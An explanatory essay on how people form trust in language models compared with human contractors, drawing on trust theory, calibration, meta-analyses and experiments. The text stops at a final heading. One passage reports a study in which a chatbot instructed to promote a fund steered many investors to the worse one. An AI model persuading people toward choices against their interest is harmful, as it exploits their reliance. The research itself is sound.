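# Trust in Language Models and in Human Contractors: How Expectations Form and Where They Go Wrong

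## What does it mean to trust a contractor or a language model?

Psychologists, philosophers and engineers study trust in language models. These are AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that are trained on large amounts of text and answer requests in words or code. People now give them work that they used to give to colleagues or outside firms, and have to judge in advance how good the work will be. Some expect results that they would not expect from a capable person in the same position, while others turn down help that would have served them well. Hired contractors are a useful comparison because their clients have long had to pay for work that they could not do or watch themselves.

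Suppose a small food company wants a market report on oat milk in Poland, with the size of the market, the main competitors and their prices, and a recommendation on whether to enter. The owner writes half a page of instructions and sends it to a freelance analyst, then pastes the same half page into a language model.

The owner may reasonably expect the freelancer to ask some questions first, deliver a report in a week or two, take figures from sources the freelancer has actually opened, and give a warning where no good figure exists. The model will return a full draft within minutes, but how far the owner can rely on it depends on the set-up. A model without tools can draw only on its training and the brief, so its prices may be out of date. An agent, which is a language model set up to do multi-step jobs with tools such as a browser or a code editor, can look up current prices, but somebody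 still has to check that it read them correctly. Neither the freelancer nor the model can know what the owner left out of the brief. If the company can deliver only chilled goods and the brief does not mention it, both reports will probably miss the problem unless somebody asks.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a willingness to depend on another's work when that work could turn out badly and nobody can fully monitor it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) proposes a similar definition for people at work: a trusting person accepts being vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not those actions can be monitored. The paper distinguishes trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves.

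Reliance means accepting, using or following the work, whatever people say about trust. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, factory controls and similar systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, with workload, time and effort affecting whether one leads to the other. The owner may distrust the model's report but use it anyway because the bank wants a document tomorrow.

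Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier theories of why one person trusts another, some of which listed as many as ten qualities, and reduced these to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. In their example, a firm trusts a technical specialist with analysis but not with a first call to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and the evidence for it includes consistent past conduct and a match between words and deeds. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter a lot early on, when a client has little besides other people's reports, and benevolence to matter more as the two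 sides get to know each other.

Lee and See adapted this scheme to machines. Ability became performance (what the system does and how reliably), integrity became process (how it works and whether that suits the situation), and benevolence became purpose (why its designers built it). They acknowledged that the last parallel is strained, because automation has no intentions of its own, though it reflects those of its designers.

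Only the judgement of ability transfers fairly easily from contractors to language models, and the owner has to make it task by task. Integrity applies in a narrower sense. Without judging a model's character, the owner can still test whether it invents sources or contradicts itself. Benevolence makes sense mainly as a question about the company behind the model and what that company designed it to do.

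Lee and See's central idea is that trust should match what a system can do. Overtrust is more confidence or reliance than the quality of the work justifies, and undertrust, which they call distrust, is less. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted its automatic navigation and failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators undertrusted automatic controllers and rejected them, losing part of the benefit. Trust should also be specific to the task. An owner who trusts the model to summarise competitors' websites has no reason yet to trust its estimate of the market's size.

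### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers would not use the word trust for a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry describes the usual view, that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, and that the possibility of betrayal shows this factor is present. The owner of a broken alarm clock may be disappointed but has not been betrayed. Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is, and candidates include goodwill and moral commitment.

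We can also rely on people without trusting them. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. The client has good reason to rely on this adviser but no reason to trust him.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, checks AI against the conditions for trust. People can have confidence in an AI system, judge it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. But the system has no goodwill and nobody can hold it responsible, so Ryan concludes that people can rely on it but cannot trust it. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy draws responsibility away from those who develop and use it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, treating talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it.

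Pritchard argues that a trustworthy informant has to present what it believes to be true, and that a generative model can't do this because it only mimics thought and so believes nothing. He acknowledges that the premise that models believe nothing is contested. It may also matter less to a client than to a philosopher. Pritchard borrows an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, of a schoolteacher who teaches evolution very well while privately rejecting it. Her pupils cannot trust her, he argues, but they can and should rely on what she tells them. Somebody buying a market report is mostly in the pupils' position. Pritchard also argues that even reliance requires safety, meaning that the good outcome could not easily have failed to happen. A parachute that opens 99% of the time may still come close to failing on every jump. That standard is right for parachutes but seems too strict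 for a market report, provided the owner has some way to find the errors.

Some philosophers take the other side. *Beyond the algorithm* summarises Simion and Kelp's view that an AI system is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to meet the obligations that come with its functions, including functions its designers intended and functions it acquired through a history of successful performance. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes starting with reliance and treating trust as a quantity that describes it. Roughly, where relying on a system is appropriate, trust is higher the less a person has to monitor it. This account comes closest to the owner's practical problem of deciding how much of the report can safely go unchecked, whether the freelancer or the model wrote it.

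### What stands behind a contractor

A client who hires a stranger seldom has to judge that stranger's character unaided. Much of the support comes from outside the two of them:

- References from earlier clients. Mayer and colleagues count credible reports from third parties among the evidence for integrity.
- Reputation. The freelancer will want other work, and a bad report can cost it. Lee and See add that people trust engineers as a group, without knowing the individual, because of the education and regulation behind the role.
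- A contract, which fixes what the freelancer owes and by when.
- Liability for negligent work, though how much of a loss the client can recover is another matter.
- Questions before the start. These bring out gaps in the brief while they are still cheap to fill.
- The right to refuse. A freelancer who knows nothing about Polish retail can turn the job down, so a careful freelancer's acceptance already tells the client something.

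Formal supports have limits. Mayer and colleagues cite earlier research that describes legal remedies as weak, impersonal substitutes for trust. Lee and See report a study in which trust fell substantially after binding contracts were removed.

Most of this evidence is weaker for a model. The provider has a reputation and terms of use, and published test results can partly replace references, although they seldom cover this client's kind of job. A model can ask questions, but the owner cannot assume that it will. Acceptance is the least informative, because a model's readiness to write the report is no evidence that it can write a good one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) compared leading models on a test of short factual questions and found that most of them rarely decline to answer, and as a result give many wrong answers.

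People may also feel that they share responsibility with a human partner but bear all of it themselves when the partner is a machine. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. Both were the same controller. Trust in the partner had more influence on whether people delegated when they thought the partner was a machine. The difference in perceived responsibility is one possible explanation.

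### Calibration and discrimination

Trust involves an expectation, so we can check it against results. Suppose a client commissions 20 reports over a year and is 90% sure, before opening each one, that it will be acceptable. If only 13 are acceptable, the client's confidence exceeds the actual success rate of 65% by 25 percentage points. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each report had an independent 90% chance of being acceptable, a set of 20 would include 13 or fewer acceptable reports only about once in 400 tries.

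Calibration is how closely people's confidence that work is right matches how often it is right. This client is badly calibrated and trusts the work too much. Discrimination is the separate ability to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. In an example from Yona and colleagues, someone who gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

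The table compares the overconfident client, A, with two other clients who received the same 20 reports. Each client has time to check ten reports closely and starts with the ones that seem most doubtful.

| Client | Confidence before opening | Acceptable reports | Average confidence minus accuracy | Bad reports found among the ten checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all 20 | 13 of 20 | 25 points | 3.5 on average |
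| B | 65% for all 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 | 3.5 on average |
| C | 90% for ten, 40% for ten | 9 of the first ten, 4 of the second | 0 | 6 |

B and C have the same average confidence and are both well calibrated, but only C can tell good reports from bad. C finds six of the seven failures, while B has to pick at random and can expect to find half. A common measure of this ability, called discrimination, is the chance that a person felt more confident about a randomly chosen good item than about a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. B scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and C scores about 0.77 out of a perfect 1.

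It would help if the model could mark the doubtful parts of its report. Yona and colleagues compare this with a doctor, whom patients trust to distinguish diagnoses from hypotheses, not to know everything. Models can do some of this. In the studies they review, several of them on GPT-4 and its contemporaries, the models' own confidence signals mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions, close to client C's score. Signals this accurate are useful but far from sufficient. In a simulation with a score of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Readers also see the model's wording and not its internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting differences a calibration gap and a discrimination gap.

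An overconfident person can still discriminate well between right and wrong answers. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of a person who is 90% confident in every correct answer and 80% confident in every wrong one, but gets only 60% right. The confidence ratings are far too high, but they are still higher for the correct answers. A client like this only needs to lower their ratings, while client B needs better information about each job. Fleming and Lau also point out that a single overall rating cannot distinguish overconfidence from poor discrimination. A survey that asks people to rate their trust in AI from one to ten has this weakness, and only a record of their judgements on individual pieces of work can correct it.

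How much people trust a language model can depend on the stakes. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT around the turn of 2025. About one in nine of those who used such models said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation. One participant trusted the information completely when a mistake would not matter, and 70 to 80% when it had to be correct. This is a sensible way to decide how much to check but a confused way to estimate accuracy, because the chance that information is correct does not depend on how someone plans to use it.

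### Expecting a miracle

Expecting a miracle from a model means expecting a result that one would not expect from a capable person with the same brief, information and checks. The owner can test an expectation by imagining a good analyst who is given the half page on oat milk and the same files, cannot ask questions, and has nobody to read the report before it goes to the bank. If that analyst would not have worked out that the company delivers only chilled goods, the owner has no good reason to expect the model to do so.

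High expectations are reasonable when a record supports them. People rightly expect a chess program to beat any grandmaster, though they would expect this of almost no person, because programs have done it repeatedly. An owner who has seen a model summarise hundreds of customer reviews, and has checked a sample for accuracy, may expect the same next month at a speed no analyst could match. A client is expecting a miracle when they would not believe a capable person could produce the result and they have no results from similar jobs to support the expectation. Even a superb record is evidence only of ability, and it cannot supply a fact that only the client knows.

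The comparison also reveals undertrust. If an owner throws out the model's whole report over one wrong price, but would have asked the analyst to correct the same error, the owner is holding the model to a stricter standard than the analyst.

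## Do people trust AI more than they trust a person?

People trust AI more for some tasks and a person more for others. Their preference also depends on who the person is and whether researchers measure what people say or what they do. Two well-known papers seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's (algorithm aversion). Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person (algorithm appreciation).

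### How preferences differ between tasks

To reconcile these findings, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people favoured AI (effect size d = 0.27). Otherwise, they favoured humans (d = −0.50).

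The statistic d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations (the standard deviation describes how widely individuals spread around an average). If people rate advisers from one to ten with a standard deviation of two points, a d of 0.27 is about half a point in AI's favour, and a d of −0.50 is one point in the human's favour. If the ratings follow a bell curve and we randomly pick one person who rated an AI and one who rated a human, the AI's rating would be higher about 58% of the time in the tasks that favour AI and about 36% of the time in the tasks that favour humans. These tendencies are clear, but many people go against them.

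People favour AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting, according to MIT Sloan. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) adds fraud detection, and lists therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis among the tasks where people resist it. Jackson Lu, a co-author of the paper, explains there that people want a recruiter or doctor to see them as distinct from other people. They may therefore turn down a system they consider more capable.

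The oat milk report from the previous section contains both kinds of task. One is forecasting how much oat milk Poles will buy. The other is advising the company on whether to enter the market, which depends on its finances, its lorries and its owner's appetite for risk. If the general pattern holds, the owner will accept the model's sales figures more readily than its recommendation. That would be a mistake if the model has no tools and the figures are three years old.

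One weakness is that coders, rather than participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task called for personal treatment. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence of where preferences differ than of what people were thinking. Familiarity with technology doesn't seem to remove the aversion, which was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use.

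### Judging advice and acting on it

People may also respond differently to advice when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates decision-makers, who choose whether to follow advice, from bystanders, who only evaluate it. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, whereas bystanders showed no significant preference. For example, people rated health plans from AI as highly as plans from humans, but were more likely to adopt the human ones. The preference for human advice weakened when the decision had little personal relevance.

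Another large meta-analysis seems to show the reverse. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 943 results from 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms compared with human staff. It reports correlations, where zero means no difference and a negative number means the machine did worse. Customers saw machines as less warm (−0.23) and somewhat less competent (−0.14), and were less inclined to say they would use them (−0.22). But the correlations for customers' actual behavior, such as choosing the machine or buying from the firm, ranged from −0.04 to −0.01, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

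Part of the conflict may come from the word "decision". Many experiments ask people whether they would follow a recommendation, which Gelbrich and colleagues would count as an intention, not behaviour. But their own evidence on behaviour is fairly thin. Only 92 of the 943 results concern it, and about 70% of the studies used imagined scenarios. The search for studies also ended in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release.

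Qin and colleagues found that where people favoured AI, they favoured it more strongly in their attitudes than in their behaviour. In both analyses, people's behaviour was closer to neutral than their stated attitudes. A survey of trust therefore probably exaggerates how differently its respondents would treat a model and a person in practice.

### The same advice under different names

Researchers can isolate the effect of a source by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the name attached to it. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) did this with 1,502 American adults in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*. Each read conversations in which a fictional patient asked about eating eggs when you have high cholesterol, going to hospital with chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to preserve fertility. The study labelled the advice as coming from a registered nurse, an "AI nurse"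 trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

In the cholesterol and chest discomfort cases, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's and 3.13 for the AI nurse's. The difference between the two AI systems was not significant, so presenting the AI as a nurse did not detectably raise its credibility. The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Medically accurate advice scored 3.46 when it matched common expectations and 3.12 when it went against them. This drop was more than twice as large for chest discomfort as for diet.

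Because these participants were bystanders, the meta-analysis described above suggests they would have no preference. But they preferred the human nurse, perhaps because she was a licensed professional and not just any human. People who doubted doctors and felt confident about managing their own health rated the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was only 0.18 and came from an exploratory analysis. In an interview for Dolan's *People trust human nurses more than AI* (2026), Landrum cautioned that the study did not test whether people can tell when medical advice is wrong.

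In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, and half of the predictions were wrong. One group was told that the predictions came from people, and the other that they came from AI. Somebody who ignored the predictions would agree with 40 of them on average. Participants agreed with an average of 48.4 when they thought the predictions came from AI and 46.9 when they thought they came from people, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

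Pearson and colleagues found that people agreed with the guidance far more often when it was correct (30.3 faces out of 40) than when it was wrong (17.3 out of 40). They conclude that people used the guidance strategically, but people who can recognise faces reasonably well would show this pattern without looking at it. In an earlier study with no guidance, people classified such faces correctly 67% of the time. At that rate, they would agree by coincidence with about 26.8 of the correct predictions and 13.2 of the wrong ones. The guidance therefore added roughly 3.5 agreements when it was right and 4 when it was wrong, so there is no sign that people knew when to follow it.

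Among people who received AI guidance, those who felt less negative about AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Trust in other people showed no comparable link to performance among those who received human guidance. The AI finding is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that feeling less negative about AI caused the poorer judgements.

### Advice that AI actually wrote

Studies that change only whether advice is labeled as coming from AI or a person leave out anything distinctive about how AI gives advice. Two experiments instead compared real answers from language models with real answers from people.

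In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024, revised 2026), Fu and Hanaki gave 87 students in Osaka 30 news articles, each written by a person, an early language model, or both. The students estimated what percentage of each article was human-written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student, and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the adviser's. A student who first says 40, sees 80 and settles on 60 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5.

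On average, students moved 59% of the way towards ChatGPT's advice and 33% towards other students' advice. Yet the two were almost equally accurate, scoring 0.721 and 0.719 on a scale where answering 50 every time scores 0.603. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, covering 129 datasets, found that people move 32% of the way towards advisers who sound poor, 37% towards those whose quality is unclear and 48% towards those who sound good. By that standard, the students treated one another as poor advisers and ChatGPT as better than a typical good one. The extra reliance on ChatGPT gained them very little. Their final accuracy was 0.734 with ChatGPT's advice and 0.727 with other students' advice.

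People gave more weight to advice from human experts than to advice from fellow students. In further sessions in 2025, 133 new participants gave linguists' advice a weight of 0.55 and ChatGPT's 0.51. The linguists' estimates were slightly less accurate than ChatGPT's (0.69 against 0.72), though the linguists, unlike the students, were not paid for accuracy. Participants never learned how accurate either adviser was, so they seem to have responded to the title of expert. Findings in other research that Fu and Hanaki review also vary with the comparison and the task. Larkin and colleagues (2022) found that people changed their decisions more for human experts than for AI in medicine and finance, while Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that people estimating numbers did not generally rely on AI more than on peers.

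In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested trust in financial advice when money was at stake and human advisers earned a commission. Their online experiment had 3,700 participants, 2,300 of whom acted as investors. Each investor set an amount to invest in each of six periods and then chose between two imaginary funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units on every payment and 9% of the final sum, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

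Which fund is better depends on the size of the payment, not on taste. With payments of 50, fund A leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units of each payment and fund B leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7. With payments of 100, A leaves 89.2 and B leaves 91.2. Growth in the index multiplies both figures equally, so it never changes which fund is better.

Some investors chose a fund alone, and others first chatted with a human or AI adviser. The AI adviser was a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers told it to promote one fund, picked at random. Each human adviser was randomly assigned a fund and earned £2.50 if the investor chose it. Investors with a human adviser knew about this payment but not which fund would trigger it. Investors in one of the chatbot groups knew that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice.

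| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a stated interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Professional financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| Ordinary participants as advisers | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Compared with that baseline, the chatbot helped people considerably when it promoted the right fund and harmed them even more when it promoted the wrong one. It influenced people more than ordinary participants did in both directions. Whether it also influenced them more than the professionals did is less certain, because that group had only 200 investors and the differences were small or borderline. Telling people about the bank's interest did not measurably change the chatbot's influence.

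Knowing how to choose a fund only partly protected investors from bad advice. Among investors for whom fund B was better, 88% chose it without advice, but only 48% did so when the bank's chatbot promoted fund A. When the researchers asked the same model to identify the better fund, it succeeded in 99% of trials. The investors who followed it to the worse fund had therefore misjudged its purpose, which the previous section distinguished from its ability.

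These results do not prove that people trust AI more as a source, because the chatbot also wrote different advice. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it who the adviser was. AI advice averaged 6.2 out of 9 and human advice 4.7, and allowing for this difference cut the chatbot's advantage from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2. However, 6.3 points remained once they also allowed for features of the language. The rating also has a weakness, since the model was judging conversations it had partly written.

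### How people can distrust AI and still rely on it

In an experiment for *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) sent 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, supposedly by either a colleague or an AI grader. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the right mark. For half of them the fair mark was 8, which made the 5 too harsh, and for the others it was 2, which made the 5 too generous.

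When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.39 points away from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought AI had given it. The gap is about 14%, or 22% after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and locations, which is the paper's headline figure. When the mark was too generous, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from AI or a colleague.

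Yet the same teachers were wary of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.3. They also rated the grader's qualities lower when they thought the grader was AI.

It is less clear why teachers left more of the harsh AI mark in place. Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people read strictness as competence. The paper's statistical analysis also attributes much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able. But on average, the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and generous marks, so this explanation needs a better test.

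Part of the answer may be that the teachers distrusted AI for reasons other than accuracy. Three in four of those who wrote down reservations raised moral concerns, such as whether AI would know that a student had been ill or came from a troubled home. A teacher can object to AI grading on these grounds and still assume that AI adds up marks correctly. Similarly, an owner who worries about what AI will do to freelancers' jobs may never think to check the model's prices.

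People also compare AI with different things in different situations. They rate a nurse above a chatbot when asked to compare the two, but someone with a question at midnight may be choosing between the chatbot and no advice. The Osaka students in 2025 trusted ChatGPT less than linguists but still revised their answers halfway towards its answers. More than a third of the investors without advice picked the worse fund, so relying on an imperfect adviser was not foolish in itself.

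Anchoring, the tendency to judge too close to the first figure one sees, affected the Greek teachers whichever label they saw. Even with a list of the correct answers, teachers who saw a colleague's harsh mark ended up well over a point from the fair mark on average. Someone who distrusts a model's estimate of the Polish market may still adjust it slightly when they ought to make a new estimate.

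People also misjudge how much they rely on guidance. In the face experiment by Pearson and colleagues, participants who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only 49.7 of the 80 faces on average. Those who said they had read it but not used it agreed on 43.5, still above the 40 we would expect if it had no influence. Asking clients how much they depend on a model will therefore give only a rough estimate.

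### Advice compared with commissioned work

Most of this research studies situations closer to asking for a second opinion than to hiring a contractor. The Osaka students had already made their own estimates and could compare them with the advice. An owner who commissions a report on Polish oat milk usually does so because they have no estimate of their own. Researchers can't calculate the weight of advice for such a client, because there is no first answer to measure a change from.

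The decisions in these experiments are also smaller than the decision to hire a contractor. Participants immediately receive one number or recommendation for free, and they lose nothing by ignoring it. A client chooses a contractor before seeing the work, and may have spent the budget and two weeks by the time the report arrives. The client then has to decide which of its dozens of claims to check.

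The human advisers in these experiments lacked most of what supports trust in a contractor. Fellow students and anonymous participants had no references, contract or reputation to protect. The advisers in the investment experiment were paid to steer the investor to a particular fund, so they were more like salespeople on commission than freelancers paid by the client. The nurse had a licence, but she and her patient were fictional.

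The grading experiment comes closest to a client's position, since the teachers had to inspect finished work and decide what to change. But they had a list of the right answers, which clients seldom have. A direct test would have clients commission a report from both a freelancer and a model, with the same brief and at realistic prices. Researchers would record what the clients expected beforehand, which claims they checked, and which errors they missed.

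## Why do people expect a machine to be more accurate than a person?

People often expect a machine to be good at tasks with a right answer before they see its work, and that expectation affects how they judge the work. This may be why the students in Osaka relied more on ChatGPT than on one another. The expectation is weaker for tasks such as reading emotions, and people may not hold it at all when the alternative is a human expert.

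### The same choices from a person and a robot

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments. In the first, 113 participants looked at two squares of visual static and picked the one that hid a faint striped pattern. They then watched another participant and a robot do the same task, and after each choice rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both sets of choices and response times in the same way from records of human performance, so the robot had no advantage in speed or accuracy.

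Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 on average and the person's at 45.7. They also rated correct choices 10.7 points higher than wrong ones, so calling the agent a robot made about four-fifths as much difference as being right. Later experiments changed the task or the description of the machine:

| What participants watched | Name for the machine | Confidence of machine | Confidence of person |
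|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern, with human timing | Robot | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Finding the pattern, with fast and regular timing | Robot | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| The same, without pictures of the agents | Computer algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | Computer algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

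In the first experiment, participants also rated the robot as more competent (d = 0.70) and more trustworthy (d = 0.33), although it had done no better. These ratings are stronger evidence that they expected accuracy than the confidence ratings, which may only reflect a belief that robots never hesitate. Both effect sizes are based on the difference between each participant's two ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve, about three in four participants thought the robot was more competent.

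In Colombatto and Fleming's fifth experiment, 52 people made a choice, saw advice from another participant or an algorithm, and could then change their minds. Colombatto and Fleming report that people switched more often after advice from the algorithm, but the size of this effect is unclear. Participants switched in about 30% of disagreements overall. The averages from the statistical model appear to be log-odds. If they are, participants switched in 87% of disagreements with the algorithm and 61% of those with the person, which is inconsistent with the overall rate. Pearson and colleagues found no reliable difference in a similar experiment with faces.

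The gap in perceived confidence was largest when people began watching the machine, especially if they had just watched a person. It shrank as they saw more choices, some of them wrong, but had not disappeared by the end.

### Where the difference comes from

Recognising emotions was the exception. Participants rated the person and the algorithm almost equally for confidence, and did not rate them significantly differently for competence or trustworthiness. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people may doubt whether a machine without feelings can recognise them in others.

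In this experiment, participants watched an algorithm and a person make choices, and rated whichever they watched second as more confident. Colombatto and Fleming think that seeing other people make odd choices improved participants' opinion of the algorithm. A simpler possibility is that the second agent benefited because ratings tended to rise as participants watched more choices.

In the last experiment, the researchers manipulated people's beliefs directly. Participants watched two algorithms search for the striped pattern and learned after every choice whether it was correct. One was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Participants then watched both again without feedback, and this time each was right about 65% of the time. Participants still rated the algorithm that had done better in the first round as more confident (58.9 against 55.1), more competent and more trustworthy.

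This is good evidence that a belief about accuracy can cause a difference in perceived confidence. It is weaker evidence that participants made a mistake, since it is sensible to expect good work from an algorithm with a good record, and nobody had told them that the better algorithm had got worse. The effect was fairly small. A 25-point difference in past accuracy produced a gap of less than 4 points in perceived confidence, compared with a gap of 8 to 12 points between machine and person in the other pattern experiments. That gap may be larger because people's general beliefs about machines are much stronger than any they can form from a few dozen choices, or because people see machines as confident for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

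The machines in these experiments were robots and algorithms, not chatbots. They picked one of a few options and gave no reasons, so we can learn from these experiments what people assume about a machine before it has written anything. A client reading a report has far more information to judge by, and some of it may mislead in other ways.

### The belief in near-perfect machines

Psychologists studying automation proposed a similar explanation. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments in which nearly 275 students did a visual detection task with help from a human or an automated aid. When asked, the students favoured automated aids, but in practice they were more likely to neglect useful help from a machine than from a person.

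The researchers explained this mismatch with a "perfect automation" schema, a ready-made set of beliefs that people apply to new cases. Someone who thinks machines rarely fail will rate one highly in advance, but will also find its errors more surprising than a person's. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. The students initially considered their automated aid trustworthy and reliable, but came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing them err. *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (Madhavan and Wiegmann, 2007) reviews research on how trust in human and machine helpers differs.

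More recent evidence suggests that whether people expect more of a machine depends heavily on how expert they think the human is. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024) gave participants a simulated X-ray task with support described as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice, and their estimates of reliability followed the same order. They were no less forgiving of the AI's failures than of the humans'.

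This may explain much of the apparent conflict with Colombatto and Fleming, where the human was just "another participant". In Osaka, too, people followed linguists at least as readily as they followed ChatGPT. The owner of the food company may expect a model to know more about Polish oat milk than a friend who offers to help, but less than an analyst who has covered the Polish market for ten years. An owner who has never worked with such an analyst may naturally compare the model with the friend.

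### Predicting few errors and demanding few errors

When people "expect" a machine to make few errors, they may be predicting this or demanding it. Suppose the model's report contains 100 prices. An owner who predicts one wrong price will probably not check them. An owner who predicts ten but would tolerate only one will check them all or refuse to use the report. A demand can be too strict or too lenient for the purpose, but only a prediction can be overconfident, because only a prediction is a belief about how accurate the model is.

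The belief that machines are nearly perfect can involve both a prediction and a demand. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* introduced a questionnaire that treats high expectations and all-or-none thinking as separate parts of this belief. People with high expectations predict that a machine will perform well. All-or-none thinking is closer to a demand, because it means regarding a machine as either working perfectly or broken.

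When a new AI system for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis misclassified its first patient, a radiology department in Copenhagen had to consider how accurate the system needed to be. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled staff at a morning conference on the error rates they would accept in reporting on this condition. The average answers were 11.3% for radiologists and radiographers and 6.8% for AI.

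Earlier research had found error rates of 10 to 14% for human readers, compared with experts, and 13% for this AI system. The staff had set a limit for human error that people roughly met, but their limit for AI was about half the system's actual error rate. The AI would have only slightly exceeded the human limit.

The poll was small and informal. The averages come from 44 people and leave out a 45th, who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would change the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have affected their answers about AI.

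In interviews for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI, because they saw mistakes as human. Most felt that technology in healthcare should not make mistakes, and asked why anyone would introduce it if it did.

Two of the women gave a better reason for a stricter limit, that an AI's errors may be systematic. A radiologist who tends to overlook one kind of tumour puts only her own patients at risk, while software with the same weakness could miss that tumour in every clinic that uses it. This argument is weaker for a single market report, though it would matter to a bank that received hundreds from the same model.

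The double standard may also be weaker when people have to weigh accuracy against other things. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* describes a conjoint study, in which patients with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. The options differed in several features, so that researchers could work out how much each feature mattered. The patients cared far more about the error rate, and about whether the result was checked, than about whether a human or an AI made the decision. They hardly cared whether the checker was human. Several wrote that they wanted no AI at all, but the rankings as a whole did not reflect this view.

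### Knowing less about AI

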